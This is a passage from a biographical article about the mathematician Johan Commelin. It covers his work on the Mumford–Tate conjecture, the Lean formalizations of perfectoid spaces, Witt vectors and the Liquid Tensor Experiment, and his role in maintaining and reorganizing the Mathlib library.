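# Johan Commelin: from arithmetic geometry to Lean and the Mathlib Initiative

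## Career and research in arithmetic geometry

Johan Commelin is a Dutch mathematician who works in arithmetic geometry, which studies polynomial equations using geometry and number theory, and in formalized mathematics, where people write definitions and proofs in a language that a computer can check. He describes himself on his homepage as director of the Mathlib Initiative, a program that pays staff to support a large shared library of such proofs, and as a part-time *universitair docent* (assistant professor) at Utrecht University. He also led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze by computer.

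Commelin wrote a bachelor's thesis on Tannaka duality for finite groups under Lenny Taelman in 2011 and a master's thesis on algebraic cycles, Chow motives and L-functions under Robin de Jong in 2013. He was a PhD student of Ben Moonen in Nijmegen from 2013 to 2017. He then spent a year as a postdoc with Carel Faber in Utrecht, and worked in Stefan Kebekus's group in Freiburg from 2018 to 2023. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page, he has been formalizing mathematics since 2018.

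Commelin started his current post in Utrecht University's mathematics department in September 2023, after announcing on 14 August in the chat thread *Utrecht (NL)* (Maletto, Commelin and colleagues, 2023) that he had arrived in the Netherlands. The Utrecht Geometry Centre's *Our members* lists him as an assistant professor. His first course that autumn was "Bewijzen in de Wiskunde" (Proofs in Mathematics). He and Paige North lead the department's logic group, which focuses on type theory and formalization, as Commelin told prospective applicants in *Assistant Professor, Utrecht University* (2026).

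### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of the definitions and proofs a user writes in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Formalization means writing mathematics in a proof assistant's language so that the program can check it. Formalizing a published proof takes more than translation, because one must also supply everything the proof leaves to expert readers, starting from the definitions.

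Users of Lean pool their work in Mathlib, an open-source library of formalized mathematics, so they can build on existing results about real numbers, groups or polynomials instead of formalizing them again for each new theorem. The library grows quickly. The Lean community reports that hundreds of proposed changes are under discussion at any time, and it approves dozens every week.

### The Mumford–Tate conjecture

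Five of the eight publications on Commelin's homepage are in geometry, and all five relate to the Mumford–Tate conjecture. The conjecture concerns algebraic varieties, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations.

An abelian variety is a projective variety whose points one can add and subtract. In dimension one, it is an elliptic curve. Over the complex numbers, an abelian variety of dimension g looks like a torus with 2g real dimensions. A K3 surface is a smooth projective surface with no first cohomology and with an algebraic 2-form that vanishes nowhere. One example is the surface defined by x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ + w⁴ = 0 in projective space. The second cohomology group of a K3 surface has rank 22, which Skorobogatov (2017) derives in *Mainz lectures* from Serre duality and the Riemann–Roch theorem.

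Cohomology assigns to a variety X a vector space that records, roughly, its holes. For an abelian variety of dimension g, the first cohomology H¹ has dimension 2g and determines the higher cohomology. If the equations of X have coefficients in a finitely generated subfield K of the complex numbers, such as the rational numbers, the cohomology carries two quite different kinds of extra structure.

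One comes from complex geometry. Over the complex numbers, the rational cohomology V splits into pieces V^{p,q}, and complex conjugation swaps V^{p,q} with V^{q,p}. This splitting is the Hodge structure. H¹ of an abelian variety of dimension g has two pieces, each of dimension g, and the information lies in their position relative to the rational vectors. Each nonzero complex number z acts on V^{p,q} as multiplication by z^{-p} z̄^{-q}, and the Mumford–Tate group MT(X) is the smallest algebraic group, with equations over the rational numbers, that contains all these transformations. For abelian varieties, Zhou and Kisin (2020) describe it equivalently in *ℓ-independence* as the group of linear maps that stabilize all Hodge cycles. A variety with more Hodge cycles therefore has a smaller group.

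The other structure comes from arithmetic. The Galois group of K consists of the symmetries of K's algebraic closure that fix every element of K. For every prime number ℓ, this group acts on a version of the cohomology of X with coefficients in the ℓ-adic numbers Q_ℓ, and this action is called a Galois representation. On an elliptic curve, the action can be seen directly in how the symmetries permute the points of order ℓ, ℓ², ℓ³ and so on. The group G_ℓ(X) is the connected component of the identity in the smallest algebraic group that contains the image of the representation.

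A theorem of Michael Artin identifies the ℓ-adic cohomology with V ⊗ Q_ℓ, so both groups live inside the same group of matrices. The Mumford–Tate conjecture is that they coincide:

G_ℓ(X) = MT(X) ⊗ Q_ℓ.

The Mumford–Tate conjecture is of interest partly because it connects the Hodge and Tate conjectures. The Hodge conjecture predicts from the Hodge structure which cohomology classes come from subvarieties, and the Tate conjecture predicts the same from the Galois action. If any two of the three conjectures hold in full generality, so does the third.

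Work of Piatetski-Shapiro, Deligne, André and Faltings proves one half of the Mumford–Tate conjecture for abelian varieties, that G_ℓ(X) lies inside MT(X) ⊗ Q_ℓ. It remains to prove that G_ℓ(X) is not smaller. Commelin (2018), in *The Mumford–Tate conjecture for products of abelian varieties*, called the conjecture "still wide open". Richard Pink had proved it for abelian varieties of dimension g with no endomorphisms beyond the integers, unless 2g is a k-th power for some odd k > 1 or one of certain binomial coefficients. These exceptions include dimension four, where 2g is 8, a cube, and that case was still open in 2018.

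### Why products are not automatic

If the conjecture holds for two abelian varieties A₁ and A₂, it does not formally follow that it holds for A₁ × A₂. The cohomology H¹ of the product is the direct sum of the two pieces, but a group acting on a direct sum need not act on the summands independently. The groups attached to the product on the Hodge side and the Galois side are both subgroups of the same G₁ × G₂, and both project onto each factor. Such a subgroup can be the whole product, the diagonal if the two factors are alike, or something in between. By Goursat's lemma, it consists of the pairs whose images match under an isomorphism between a quotient of G₁ and a quotient of G₂, and no formal argument guarantees that this isomorphism is the same on both sides.

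The smallest example of the problem is a pair of elliptic curves E₁ and E₂ without complex multiplication, meaning that the only endomorphisms of each curve are multiplications by integers. As Zhou and Kisin note, the Mumford–Tate group of each curve is then GL₂, the four-dimensional group of invertible 2 × 2 matrices. By a classical theorem of Jean-Pierre Serre, the corresponding group on the Galois side is also GL₂.

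For E₁ × E₂, both groups therefore consist of pairs of matrices (g, h) in GL₂ × GL₂, which has dimension 8. The determinant of g gives the action on the second cohomology of E₁, which is one-dimensional and is the same for every elliptic curve. So det g = det h, and both groups have dimension at most 7.

Quotienting by scalar matrices turns GL₂ into the simple group PGL₂, which limits how much smaller the groups can be. By Goursat's lemma, a subgroup of PGL₂ × PGL₂ that projects onto both factors is either the whole product or the graph of an automorphism of PGL₂. In the first case, the original group consists of all pairs with equal determinant and has dimension 7. In the second case, because every automorphism of PGL₂ is a change of basis, we can choose bases so that every pair (g, h) in the group satisfies h = cg for some scalar c. Equal determinants force c² = 1, and because the group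 is connected, c = 1. The group is then a single copy of GL₂, of dimension 4.

So each group has dimension 4 or 7, and it remains to show that the two dimensions are always equal. If the Galois group has dimension 4 at some prime ℓ, the two Galois representations become isomorphic over a finite extension of K. A theorem that Gerd Faltings proved in 1983 then gives an isogeny between the curves, which is a surjective homomorphism with finite kernel. If the Mumford–Tate group has dimension 4, the Hodge structures are isomorphic, which also gives an isogeny. Conversely, isogenous abelian varieties have isomorphic motives, a fact that *The fullness conjectures for products of elliptic curves* (2023) also uses, so if the curves are isogenous, both groups have dimension 4. Both groups are therefore GL₂ if the curves are isogenous over the algebraic closure of K, and the group of pairs in GL₂ ×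 GL₂ with equal determinant if they are not. Without Faltings's theorem, the group theory would not exclude two curves with a Mumford–Tate group of dimension 7 and a Galois group of dimension 4.

### The first case and the thesis

Commelin's first published result, in *The Mumford-Tate conjecture for the product of an abelian surface* (2016), was a proof of the conjecture for the second cohomology of A × X, where A is an abelian surface and X is a K3 surface. That cohomology is the direct sum of H²(A) and H²(X). Earlier work had covered each summand, so the only difficulty was the possible relations between them.

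The proof has four cases, which use very different methods. Part of it uses number fields. A tie at the prime ℓ can force two fields, one attached to each group, to share a factor over Q_ℓ, but a quadratic field and a field of degree at most five share a factor at every prime only if they are the same field. If the fields differ, there is no tie at some prime, and one such prime is enough for a compatible system of representations. A related lemma grew out of a question on the website MathOverflow about how simple a group over the rationals remains over Q_ℓ. The last case needs geometry specific to K3 surfaces, namely how X behaves when its equations are reduced modulo a prime of K.

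In his thesis, finished in the summer of 2017, Commelin sought a general tool, since an argument with four cases for one pair of surfaces does not extend easily. The thesis covers the Mumford–Tate conjecture for products of K3 surfaces and a property of abelian motives called ℓ-adic compatibility. His homepage lists the thesis with an erratum.

An abelian motive is, in practice, a piece of the cohomology of an abelian variety, up to a standard twist, with its own Hodge structure and a Galois representation for every prime ℓ. Although a K3 surface is not an abelian variety, its cohomology also has this form.

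Compatibility concerns how the representations for different ℓ relate. For example, if an elliptic curve over the rationals has good reduction at a prime p, then a distinguished Galois symmetry, the Frobenius element at p, acts on the ℓ-adic H¹ with characteristic polynomial t² − at + p, where a is p + 1 minus the number of points of the curve modulo p. This polynomial does not depend on ℓ. Serre made this agreement between different ℓ into a definition, and Goro Shimura showed that H¹ of any abelian variety satisfies it.

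*On compatibility of the ℓ-adic realisations of an abelian motive* (Commelin 2019), a paper taken from the thesis, proves that these realisations satisfy a property Commelin calls quasi-compatibility for every abelian motive. This property is slightly weaker than Serre's compatibility condition, because the characteristic polynomials have to agree only for some power of Frobenius, which may vary from place to place. Results of Abhijit Laskar already gave Serre's condition, but only for a large class of abelian motives. Commelin's theorem also implies that the Mumford–Tate conjecture for an abelian motive does not depend on ℓ, so proving it at one prime is enough to prove it at every prime.

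In the proof, Commelin puts the motive in a family over a Shimura variety, a space that parametrizes Hodge structures of a given type. Mark Kisin proved that every point of such a space modulo p is isogenous to one that lifts to a point with complex multiplication. At that point the Mumford–Tate group is commutative, and the claim reduces to Shimura's theorem for abelian varieties.

### The product theorem

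This let Commelin treat all products at once. In a paper published in *Algebraic Geometry* in 2019, he proved that if the Mumford–Tate conjecture is true for A₁ and A₂, it is true for A₁ × A₂. He proved this for abelian motives in general, and showed that those satisfying the conjecture are closed under direct sums, tensor products, duals and direct summands. The K3 half of the thesis follows as a special case, because Sergey Tankeev had shown that K3 surfaces satisfy the conjecture, and the cohomology of a product of surfaces is the tensor product of their cohomologies.

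The argument follows the same outline as the one for elliptic curves, with an extra obstacle in the middle. Commelin first deals with the centres of the groups, using a theorem of Henry Pohlmann on complex multiplication. He then replaces A₁ and A₂ by motives M₁ and M₂ that capture only the remaining, semisimple part, and breaks these up until each group is simple over the rationals. If the Galois group of M₁ ⊕ M₂ is smaller than the full product at one prime, Goursat's lemma gives an isomorphism between parts of the two representations there, and quasi-compatibility extends it to every prime.

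For elliptic curves, Faltings's theorem would now complete the proof, but it does not apply directly to M₁ and M₂, which are not the H¹ of any abelian variety. Commelin therefore uses a construction by Pierre Deligne that builds an abelian variety from such a motive. Its input is essentially a Dynkin diagram, the graph that classifies a simple group, together with a Galois action and some marked nodes. The diagrams for M₁ and M₂ have to match over the rationals, whereas the previous step matches them only one prime at a time.

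*The Mumford–Tate conjecture for products of abelian varieties* (2018) proves this step mostly through careful bookkeeping, but the idea is simple. The Galois action on the relevant nodes involves at most a quadratic extension of number fields, and the primes that split in a quadratic extension determine it, so local agreement implies global agreement. After a finite extension of the field, the two new abelian varieties have isomorphic Galois representations. Faltings's theorem now applies and shows that they are isogenous, so M₁ and M₂ have isomorphic Hodge structures. A relation between M₁ and M₂ on the Galois side therefore implies the same relation on the Hodge side.

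Adrian Vasiu had proved a similar theorem in 2008, but had to leave out abelian varieties whose Mumford–Tate group has a simple factor of type D₄ᴴ. This is the only type in Commelin's list that can change into another when one passes from the rationals to Q_ℓ. Commelin credits his stronger result mostly to the compatibility theorem and to Kisin's work behind it. He wrote that he did "not claim to fully grasp the details" of Vasiu's proof, which is long and technical.

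Every abelian variety is isogenous to a product of simple ones, so the theorem reduces the conjecture for abelian varieties to the simple case. It does not settle any open simple case, including the fourfolds that Pink's theorem does not cover. Beyond abelian varieties, Floccari (2019), in *On the Mumford–Tate conjecture for hyperkähler varieties*, proved the conjecture for two families of higher-dimensional relatives of K3 surfaces and for all their self-products.

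Commelin and Victoria Cantoral Farfán proved that the Mumford–Tate conjecture implies the algebraic Sato–Tate conjecture of Grzegorz Banaszak and Kiran Kedlaya, which predicts that a single algebraic group over the rationals underlies the ℓ-adic Galois images for all ℓ. Commelin and Penegini showed in *On the cohomology of surfaces with pg = q = 2* (2019) that the cohomology of certain complex surfaces comes from an abelian surface and a "K3 partner", and deduced the Tate and Mumford–Tate conjectures for some families of these surfaces.

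## Formalization projects and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

Commelin came to Lean in 2018. In late 2017 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, and Patrick Massot, a topologist at Orsay, had independently thought of formalizing perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze had introduced in 2012. In *What is the point of computers?*, Buzzard (2021) recalls that Commelin then "appeared in the Lean Zulip chatroom" and that the three of them decided to attempt the formalization.

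By November 2018 Commelin was welcoming newcomers there. When Gindi (2018), in *Hello*, asked how things were going, Commelin answered "pretty good" and said one of the biggest problems was "lack of (wo)man-power". Slides by Hölzl, who then maintained Mathlib with Mario Carneiro, already list him as a contributor. According to the Simons Foundation's *Quanta Books Releases The Proof in the Code* (2026), Kevin Hartnett's history of Lean, *The Proof in the Code*, follows Commelin as one of Lean's four biggest proponents.

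### Perfectoid spaces

Perfectoid spaces belong to p-adic geometry, where a number counts as small if a high power of a fixed prime p divides it. Scholze's key theorem about them, the tilting correspondence, relates geometry in characteristic zero to geometry in characteristic p, where adding p copies of 1 gives 0. In *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (2019), Buzzard, Commelin and Massot formalized only the definition, because they estimated that formalizing Scholze's results would take many person-decades.

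The definition of a perfectoid space starts with a ring A that has a topology, and a subring A⁺. The points of the associated space are continuous valuations on A, which measure the size of its elements and must be at most 1 on A⁺. One then attaches a complete ring of "functions" to each open set and a valuation to each point, and glues such spaces together. The result is perfectoid if the rings meet a few more conditions, chiefly that every element of a certain subring is a p-th power up to a multiple of p. Formalizing the definition took months and thousands of lines of Lean, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019).

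Some of the work was harder than proving lemmas. One difficulty was completion, which adds the missing limits to a ring, as when the real numbers are constructed from the rationals. Bourbaki's textbook, the team's main source, uses one notation for three slightly different completions of a topological group. This is harmless on paper because the three are isomorphic. But Lean looks up the structure on an object automatically, and on a completed group it could find two, one from the completion and one from the group operations. A theorem shows that they are equal, but the lookup treats structures as the same only if they are equal by definition. The team solved this by reorganizing the theory around a more general theorem on extending functions, which also made Bourbaki's two-step construction of a completed ring unnecessary.

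A similar clash delayed them for a week. Lean could find two different algebraic structures on the ideals of a ring, and part of the work had to wait until Mathlib's maintainers accepted a pull request, a proposed change to the library.

The team had only one example of a perfectoid space, the empty one, and even that took some work. Mathematicians know that two natural topologies on the space of valuations coincide, and use both. The team chose one and did not formalize the proof that they coincide, which they thought would take months. The claim that their definition agrees with the literature therefore depends partly on a theorem checked only on paper.

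The project proved nothing new about perfectoid spaces, and Buzzard cheerfully calls it a marketing strategy, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The strategy worked, as mathematics departments invited the three to speak, and the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* and its British and French counterparts asked them for survey articles.

### Witt vectors

Commelin's project with Robert Lewis of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam involved much more calculation. A p-adic integer is a number in base p with infinitely many digits to the left, and one adds such numbers by carrying. Witt vectors allow "digits" from any commutative ring R. A Witt vector is an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … of elements of R, and fixed polynomials do the carrying. In the sum of x and y, the first entry is x₀ + y₀ and the second is

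x₁ + y₁ + (x₀^p + y₀^p − (x₀ + y₀)^p)/p.

For p = 2, the fraction is −x₀y₀. Over the integers modulo 2, adding 1 to itself therefore gives 0 in the first position and carries a 1 to the second, as in binary.

The formula makes sense in every ring only if the fraction simplifies to a polynomial with integer coefficients, and the same is true of the much messier expressions in later entries. In *Formalizing the Ring of Witt Vectors*, Commelin and Lewis (2020) describe their proofs of this as "long, slow, and unreadable, just as they are on paper".

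Other identities turned out to be easier than expected. Each Witt vector has "ghost components",

w_n = x₀^{p^n} + p·x₁^{p^{n−1}} + … + p^n·x_n,

and these add and multiply entry by entry. If one can divide by p in R, the ghost components determine the vector, so it is enough to check an identity on them. If the identity uses nothing but the ring axioms, it then holds in every ring, because one can first prove it for polynomials with rational coefficients. Textbooks tend to skip this justification. Commelin and Lewis built it into Lean, along with a small program for the routine steps, and typical proofs shrank to two or three lines. One operator, the Frobenius, did not fit the general method because of what they call "a very painful off-by-one error", and they had to construct its polynomials by hand.

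They proved that the Witt vectors over the integers modulo p form a ring isomorphic to the p-adic integers. The core takes about 3,500 lines, which they estimate correspond to seven dense pages of a survey by Michiel Hazewinkel. This excludes 1,000 lines on p-adic numbers and many thousands more of preliminaries. An early attempt had failed because Lean's search for algebraic structure was inexplicably slow, and fixing this required changes to both Lean and Mathlib.

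### Scholze's challenge

Nobody seriously doubted the mathematics in these two projects. In the third, the author of the proof was himself unsure of it.

In July 2019 Scholze spent a week working out in his head a proof in condensed mathematics, a replacement for topological spaces that he was developing with Dustin Clausen. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he finished it that Friday while hungover, because he feared he could not reconstruct the argument after the weekend. He wrote it down that November, and a year later asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it.

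Buzzard passed the question to Commelin and a few others. Commelin thought Scholze's name would be "an enormous boost for Lean", but the work could take a year or more, and he worried that other mathematicians would just say, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it". So he asked Scholze to state publicly why the check mattered. Scholze published the challenge on Buzzard's Xena blog on 5 December 2020. They named it after Liquid Tension Experiment, a progressive rock band they both enjoy. The band had not released an album since 1999, but announced a new one nine days after the post, as Commelin (2022) noted in his talk slides.

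In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze explained his doubts about the proof. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and every study group on condensed mathematics that he knew of had stopped short of this proof. Since others would use the theorem as a black box, a mistake could go unnoticed. He had also once convinced leading mathematicians that he had proved the weight-monodromy conjecture, but that proof turned out to contain a fatal mistake. He thought that "being 99.9% sure is not enough" and that the new theorem might be his most important so far.

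### What the theorem says

Let 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1 be real numbers, S a profinite set and V a p-Banach space. Clausen and Scholze's theorem is that

Ext^i(M_{p′}(S), V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1,

where the Ext groups are those of condensed abelian groups.

A profinite set is a limit of finite sets. One example is the set of infinite strings of decimal digits, because cutting every string off after n digits leaves only finitely many possibilities. Scholze points out that pupils learn to build the interval from 0 to 1 out of this set by treating 0.0999… and 0.1000… as the same number. A condensed set similarly describes a space by recording how every profinite set maps into it.

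Condensed abelian groups have an algebraic advantage over topological abelian groups. The problem with topological groups appears in the identity map from the real numbers with the discrete topology, where every point is isolated, to the real numbers with the usual topology. This map is continuous and has trivial kernel and cokernel, but it is not an isomorphism because its inverse is not continuous. Homological algebra relies on maps with trivial kernel and cokernel being isomorphisms, so its usual tools fail for topological abelian groups. They work for condensed abelian groups, where the same map has a nonzero cokernel.

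A p-Banach space is a complete real vector space whose norm scales as ‖av‖ = |a|^p ‖v‖, so for p = 1 it is an ordinary Banach space. The elements of M_{p′}(S) are a kind of measure that gives a real weight to each subset of S that is both open and closed. For each measure, a single bound on the sum of |weight|^{p′} holds for every partition of S into finitely many such subsets.

Ext¹(A, B) classifies the ways to build a larger group that contains B and has quotient A. It is zero if the direct sum A ⊕ B is essentially the only way. The higher Ext groups measure related obstructions. So any larger group that contains V and has the space of measures M_{p′}(S) as its quotient is essentially the direct sum of the two. Therefore, if V sits inside a larger group W, every map from M_{p′}(S) to the quotient W/V lifts to W, much as it would for a free module in ordinary algebra.

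Clausen and Scholze use the theorem to show that "liquid" vector spaces, in which one can integrate functions on profinite sets against such measures, form a category in which homological algebra works. Much of real functional analysis can then be done with algebra.

The gap between p′ and p is needed to handle extensions. Clausen and Scholze first tried ordinary measures, with exponent 1, but the resulting category was not closed under extensions. For example, the Ribe extension is built from Banach spaces but is not locally convex. By a theorem of Kalton, however, any extension of p-Banach spaces is p′-Banach for every p′ < p, so lowering the exponent slightly is enough.

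### Theorem 9.4

Commelin first stated the theorem in Lean. He and Massot then edited and expanded Scholze's lecture notes into a blueprint, a detailed human-readable plan whose steps link to the matching Lean code. *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, Commelin and Massot, 2023) is a later version of that plan. Commelin posted self-contained pieces in the Lean chatroom, and people picked the ones they knew how to do. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on Gordan's lemma because it was close to his work in combinatorial geometry. Scholze answered questions in the chat throughout.

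The team first aimed to formalize Theorem 9.4 of the lecture notes, which contained the part Scholze was least sure of, and then to deduce the theorem about Ext groups from it.

The real numbers do not break up into profinite pieces, so Scholze's proof replaces them with Laurent series Σ aₙTⁿ with integer coefficients. Setting T = 1/10 turns such a series into a decimal expansion with arbitrary integers as digits, and every real number has such an expansion. If the coefficients are bounded, each has finitely many possible values, so the bounded series form profinite sets. But the sum of two bounded series can exceed the bound, so the proof must track sizes at every step.

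Theorem 9.4 concerns complexes, which are sequences of groups and maps where any two successive maps compose to zero. Roughly, it states that if a map sends an element to something small, that element must be close to the image of the previous map, with explicit constants for how close. The constants may depend on the length of the part of the complex considered, but the same constants must work for every finite set S and every V. The statement proved by induction to establish the theorem has six alternating quantifiers, ∀∃∀∃∀∃, and Scholze wrote that it may be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

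In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, an account for Dutch mathematicians, Commelin (2021) writes that he got stuck when he tried to follow the proof on paper. The team went through it a lemma or a few lines at a time, and translating each piece into Lean often made the next step clearer. He had expected this part to take about a year, but it took less than six months. Quanta Magazine reports that he entered the final keystroke at 1:10 a.m. on 29 May 2021. The Lean community's code page for the project, *lean liquid*, dates the announcement to 28 May. The two dates are consistent if Quanta used Freiburg time, since it was still 28 May in UTC.

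The team found typos and inaccuracies, and sometimes had to adjust a lemma, but the proof held. Scholze called one such slip "precisely the kind of oversight I was worried about" in his second post on the Xena blog, *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (June 2021), which Commelin quotes. The argument might have collapsed if the constants had been very different from what Scholze had claimed.

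Scholze also wrote that the formalization had shown him what makes the proof work, namely that it reduces a non-convex problem over the real numbers to a convex one over the integers. One can see how from a short inequality. Set T = 1/2 and r = (1/2)^{p′}. Then

|Σ aₙ2^{−n}|^{p′} ≤ Σ |aₙ|^{p′} rⁿ ≤ Σ |aₙ| rⁿ.

The second step holds because the aₙ are integers, and |a|^{p′} ≤ |a| for every integer a. The exponent p′ makes the left-hand side non-convex. It no longer applies to the coefficients on the right, so the sum there behaves like an ordinary norm. Scholze told Quanta that he now thought it sensible in principle to "formalize whatever you want in Lean".

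Quanta's July 2021 article also reported that Lean had verified Scholze's work as "100% correct". That was premature, because Lean had not yet checked the step from Theorem 9.4 to the Ext groups.

### The homological algebra

The second half was less risky mathematically but needed far more groundwork. Theorem 9.4 does not directly involve condensed groups, and Mathlib did not yet contain the theory needed to define Ext for them. The Lean community's progress report *Liquid Tensor Experiment* describes who supplied it. Scott Morrison contributed definitions of Ext and Tor. Adam Topaz proved that categories of sheaves such as the condensed abelian groups are abelian, and he and Riccardo Brasca formalized the snake lemma. Andrew Yang worked on the category of complexes up to homotopy. Filippo Nuccio worked on the passage from Laurent series to real measures, which turns the question about M_{p′}(S)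 into one about spaces of series.

Scholze's proof also relied on Breen–Deligne resolutions, which replace a group A with a complex of simpler groups. Nobody had formalized the homotopy theory behind the proof that they exist. The team realized that two of their properties were enough. The construction is functorial, so maps between groups give maps between complexes, and it sends A ⊕ A to two copies of the complex of A, up to homotopy. A more elementary construction by Saunders Mac Lane, called Q′, has both properties. Unlike a Breen–Deligne resolution, Q′(A) is not a resolution of A, so the team needed a further lemma:

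If Ext^i(Q′(A), B) = 0 for all i ≥ 0, then Ext^i(A, B) = 0 for all i ≥ 0.

As far as they knew, this lemma was not in the literature. Commelin writes that they developed the new technique with Scholze, and that it was easier to prove and apply than the original. So the proof that Lean checked differs at this point from the one Scholze had asked about.

The team finished on 14 July 2022, during a workshop at ICERM, a mathematics institute in Providence, and Topaz labelled his change to the code "DONE". (A timeline by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, wrongly dates completion to July 2021.) The code had 90,967 lines and 2,360 definitions. When asked how he felt, Commelin said he expected muscle pains in his face from grinning. In *blogpost*, Commelin (2022) credits Topaz with "vast amounts of homological algebra and condensed mathematics" and names sixteen other people who worked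 on the formalization.

### Are the definitions right?

Lean checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions match what mathematicians mean by them. If the team had accidentally defined Ext to be always zero, the theorem would have been trivial and Lean would have accepted it. Only the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on pose this risk. Most of the 2,360 definitions appear only inside the proof, where a mistake cannot make a false statement provable.

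After they finished, the team joked about the Ext problem and then took it seriously. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes a folder of examples containing Lean proofs of facts about each object in the statement. A wrong definition would probably violate these facts.

Some of these facts determine the object completely. They proved that Lean's real numbers are an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least one, and that any two such fields are isomorphic in exactly one way. For Ext, they proved that Ext⁰ is the group of homomorphisms and that the Ext groups together form a universal δ-functor, which determines all the higher groups once Ext⁰ is known. They also did a standard first exercise, proving that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n, which is enough to show that Ext is not always zero.

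Other checks are weaker. The team proved that M_p(S) matches a description in terms of continuous linear functionals, which is closer to how an analyst would define measures. For p-Banach spaces, they proved the expected properties and constructed one example, the space of sequences for which Σ|aᵢ|^p is finite. The example matters because the theorem would be worthless if only trivial spaces met the definition. The perfectoid project lacked this check because its only example was the empty space.

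Readers still have to decide whether these are the right tests and whether there are enough of them. They also have to compare the Lean statement with Scholze's. Clausen and Scholze avoid set-theoretic problems by limiting the size of profinite sets, whereas the Lean version uses a hierarchy of universes, which is closer to the "pyknotic" sets of Clark Barwick and Peter Haine. The team acknowledges this difference, but readers cannot use Lean to determine whether it matters.

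Scholze had also asked for somewhat more than the team set out to check. He wanted a formalization of the theorem about the category of liquid vector spaces. He wrote that this theorem comes down to the vanishing of the Ext groups by a "not completely obvious, but very safe reduction", which the Liquid Tensor Experiment did not include.

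## Maintaining Mathlib, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative

Commelin is one of the maintainers who check that definitions are right before they enter Mathlib, whereas readers of the Liquid Tensor Experiment have to judge its definitions for themselves. The maintainers also judge whether a definition will be convenient to use. There are usually several ways to define a concept, and a poor choice makes all later work harder, as the perfectoid team found with completions. *Growing Mathlib* (2025), which Commelin co-wrote with Baanen, Ballard and others, gives this as one reason for reviewing every change even though Lean has already checked the proofs.

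### One pull request

In the summer of 2025, a contributor opened a pull request to add 696 lines on free monads, which programmers use to represent a sequence of operations as data. Like every pull request, it first had to pass automatic tests, which confirm that Mathlib still compiles, so newcomers don't have to worry about breaking someone else's proof. Programs called linters check for common mistakes and bad style. One script posts a summary of any renamed theorems, and another labels the pull request by subject.

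Anyone may then review the pull request, and the review guidelines range from formatting to whether the material fits the library's design. The author revises, and the reviewers look again. When a member of the reviewer team is satisfied, they post the comment "maintainer merge", which notifies the maintainers. A maintainer makes the final decision, and a bot adds the approved change to the library if the tests still pass.

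The free monad proposal had 146 comments and two approvals when Baanen and colleagues took a snapshot of the queue. It had waited a total of 66 days for review, nobody had taken responsibility for it, and it still needed a maintainer's decision.

Accepted code needs upkeep because Mathlib keeps changing. Anyone who alters a definition must repair the proofs in the library that depend on it. Projects outside Mathlib can break too, so when someone renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and triggers a warning that gives the new one. A new version of Lean also comes out every month, and the community tests Mathlib against daily previews to catch problems early.

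Commelin has done a good deal of this upkeep himself. Between 2021 and 2023 the community moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in effect a different language. Most of the work took ten months, during which people converted about a million lines, roughly a dozen files a day. Where a faithful translation was impossible, they left a "porting note" describing the workaround. By the summer of 2023 there were well over 5,000 notes. Commelin, Anne Baanen and Kim Morrison dealt with more than two thirds of them in the first quarter of 2025. Many were obsolete by then, because Lean 4 had gained the missing features.

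### The 2022 reorganization

On 18 July 2022, four days after the Liquid Tensor Experiment ended, Commelin told the community in *PSA* (2022) that the queue of pull requests had "sky-rocketed" over the previous few weeks. Neglected pull requests were holding up other work. He asked for a few more days to develop a solution, but the maintainers did not publish their plan until 9 September.

Commelin (2022), in *mathlib organization*, attributed the problem partly to Mathlib's structure. Its 25 maintainers were each nominally responsible for everything, including reviewing, the test servers, the website, chat moderation, passwords and discussions about funding. The community could not give someone only one of these jobs, which made appointing a maintainer "an unnecessarily weighty decision". The maintainers also discussed all of it in one private channel, which kept many discussions private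 that could have been public.

The plan split up these jobs. An admin team of five to eight people would handle procedure and disputes, and the members of all teams would elect it every year with equal votes. Maintainers would serve renewable two-year terms and remain responsible for what enters Mathlib. A new group of reviewers would take over much of the detailed reading. Commelin compared maintainers to journal editors. He wanted a reviewer's approval to be nearly final, with the maintainer checking only that the change fitted the library as a whole.

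The plan also addressed who was responsible for a pull request. People felt that anyone who had commented on one a few times had claimed it, so others stayed away even if the commenter never returned. Under the new rules, maintainers who wanted the final say would assign the pull request to themselves. If nobody did, the group for that subject had to find someone.

Nine reviewers had accepted by the end of September. That October, Macbeth (2022) announced the first admin team in *New teams*. Its eight members included Commelin and Leonardo de Moura. Commelin also joined the five-person team that runs the automatic tests. He was still on the admin team in 2025.

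Three years later, the number of maintainers had hardly changed. In *Growing mathlib*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Rothgang (2025) counted 26 maintainers and 27 further reviewers. (The paper gives "around 30" maintainers.) So most of the growth was in the reviewers' group, which Commelin's plan had created. Reviewing also became a way to train maintainers. Michael Rothgang, a mathematician in Bonn, became a reviewer in May 2024 and a maintainer in October 2025, according to the University of Bonn's *mathlib contributions*.

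Of 4,986 recently merged pull requests, 1,659 (about a third) first received a "maintainer merge", the command reviewers use to formally recommend a change to the maintainers. This share may slightly overstate how much the maintainers delegated, since they can use the same command to ask a colleague for a second look. Maintainers approved the other two thirds without a formal recommendation from a reviewer.

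### Problems of scale

By August 2025 Mathlib had 1.9 million lines, and some designs that had worked well when the library was smaller had become slow. The clearest example in *Growing Mathlib* concerns Lean's automatic lookup of algebraic structure, which had also caused problems in the perfectoid and Witt vector projects.

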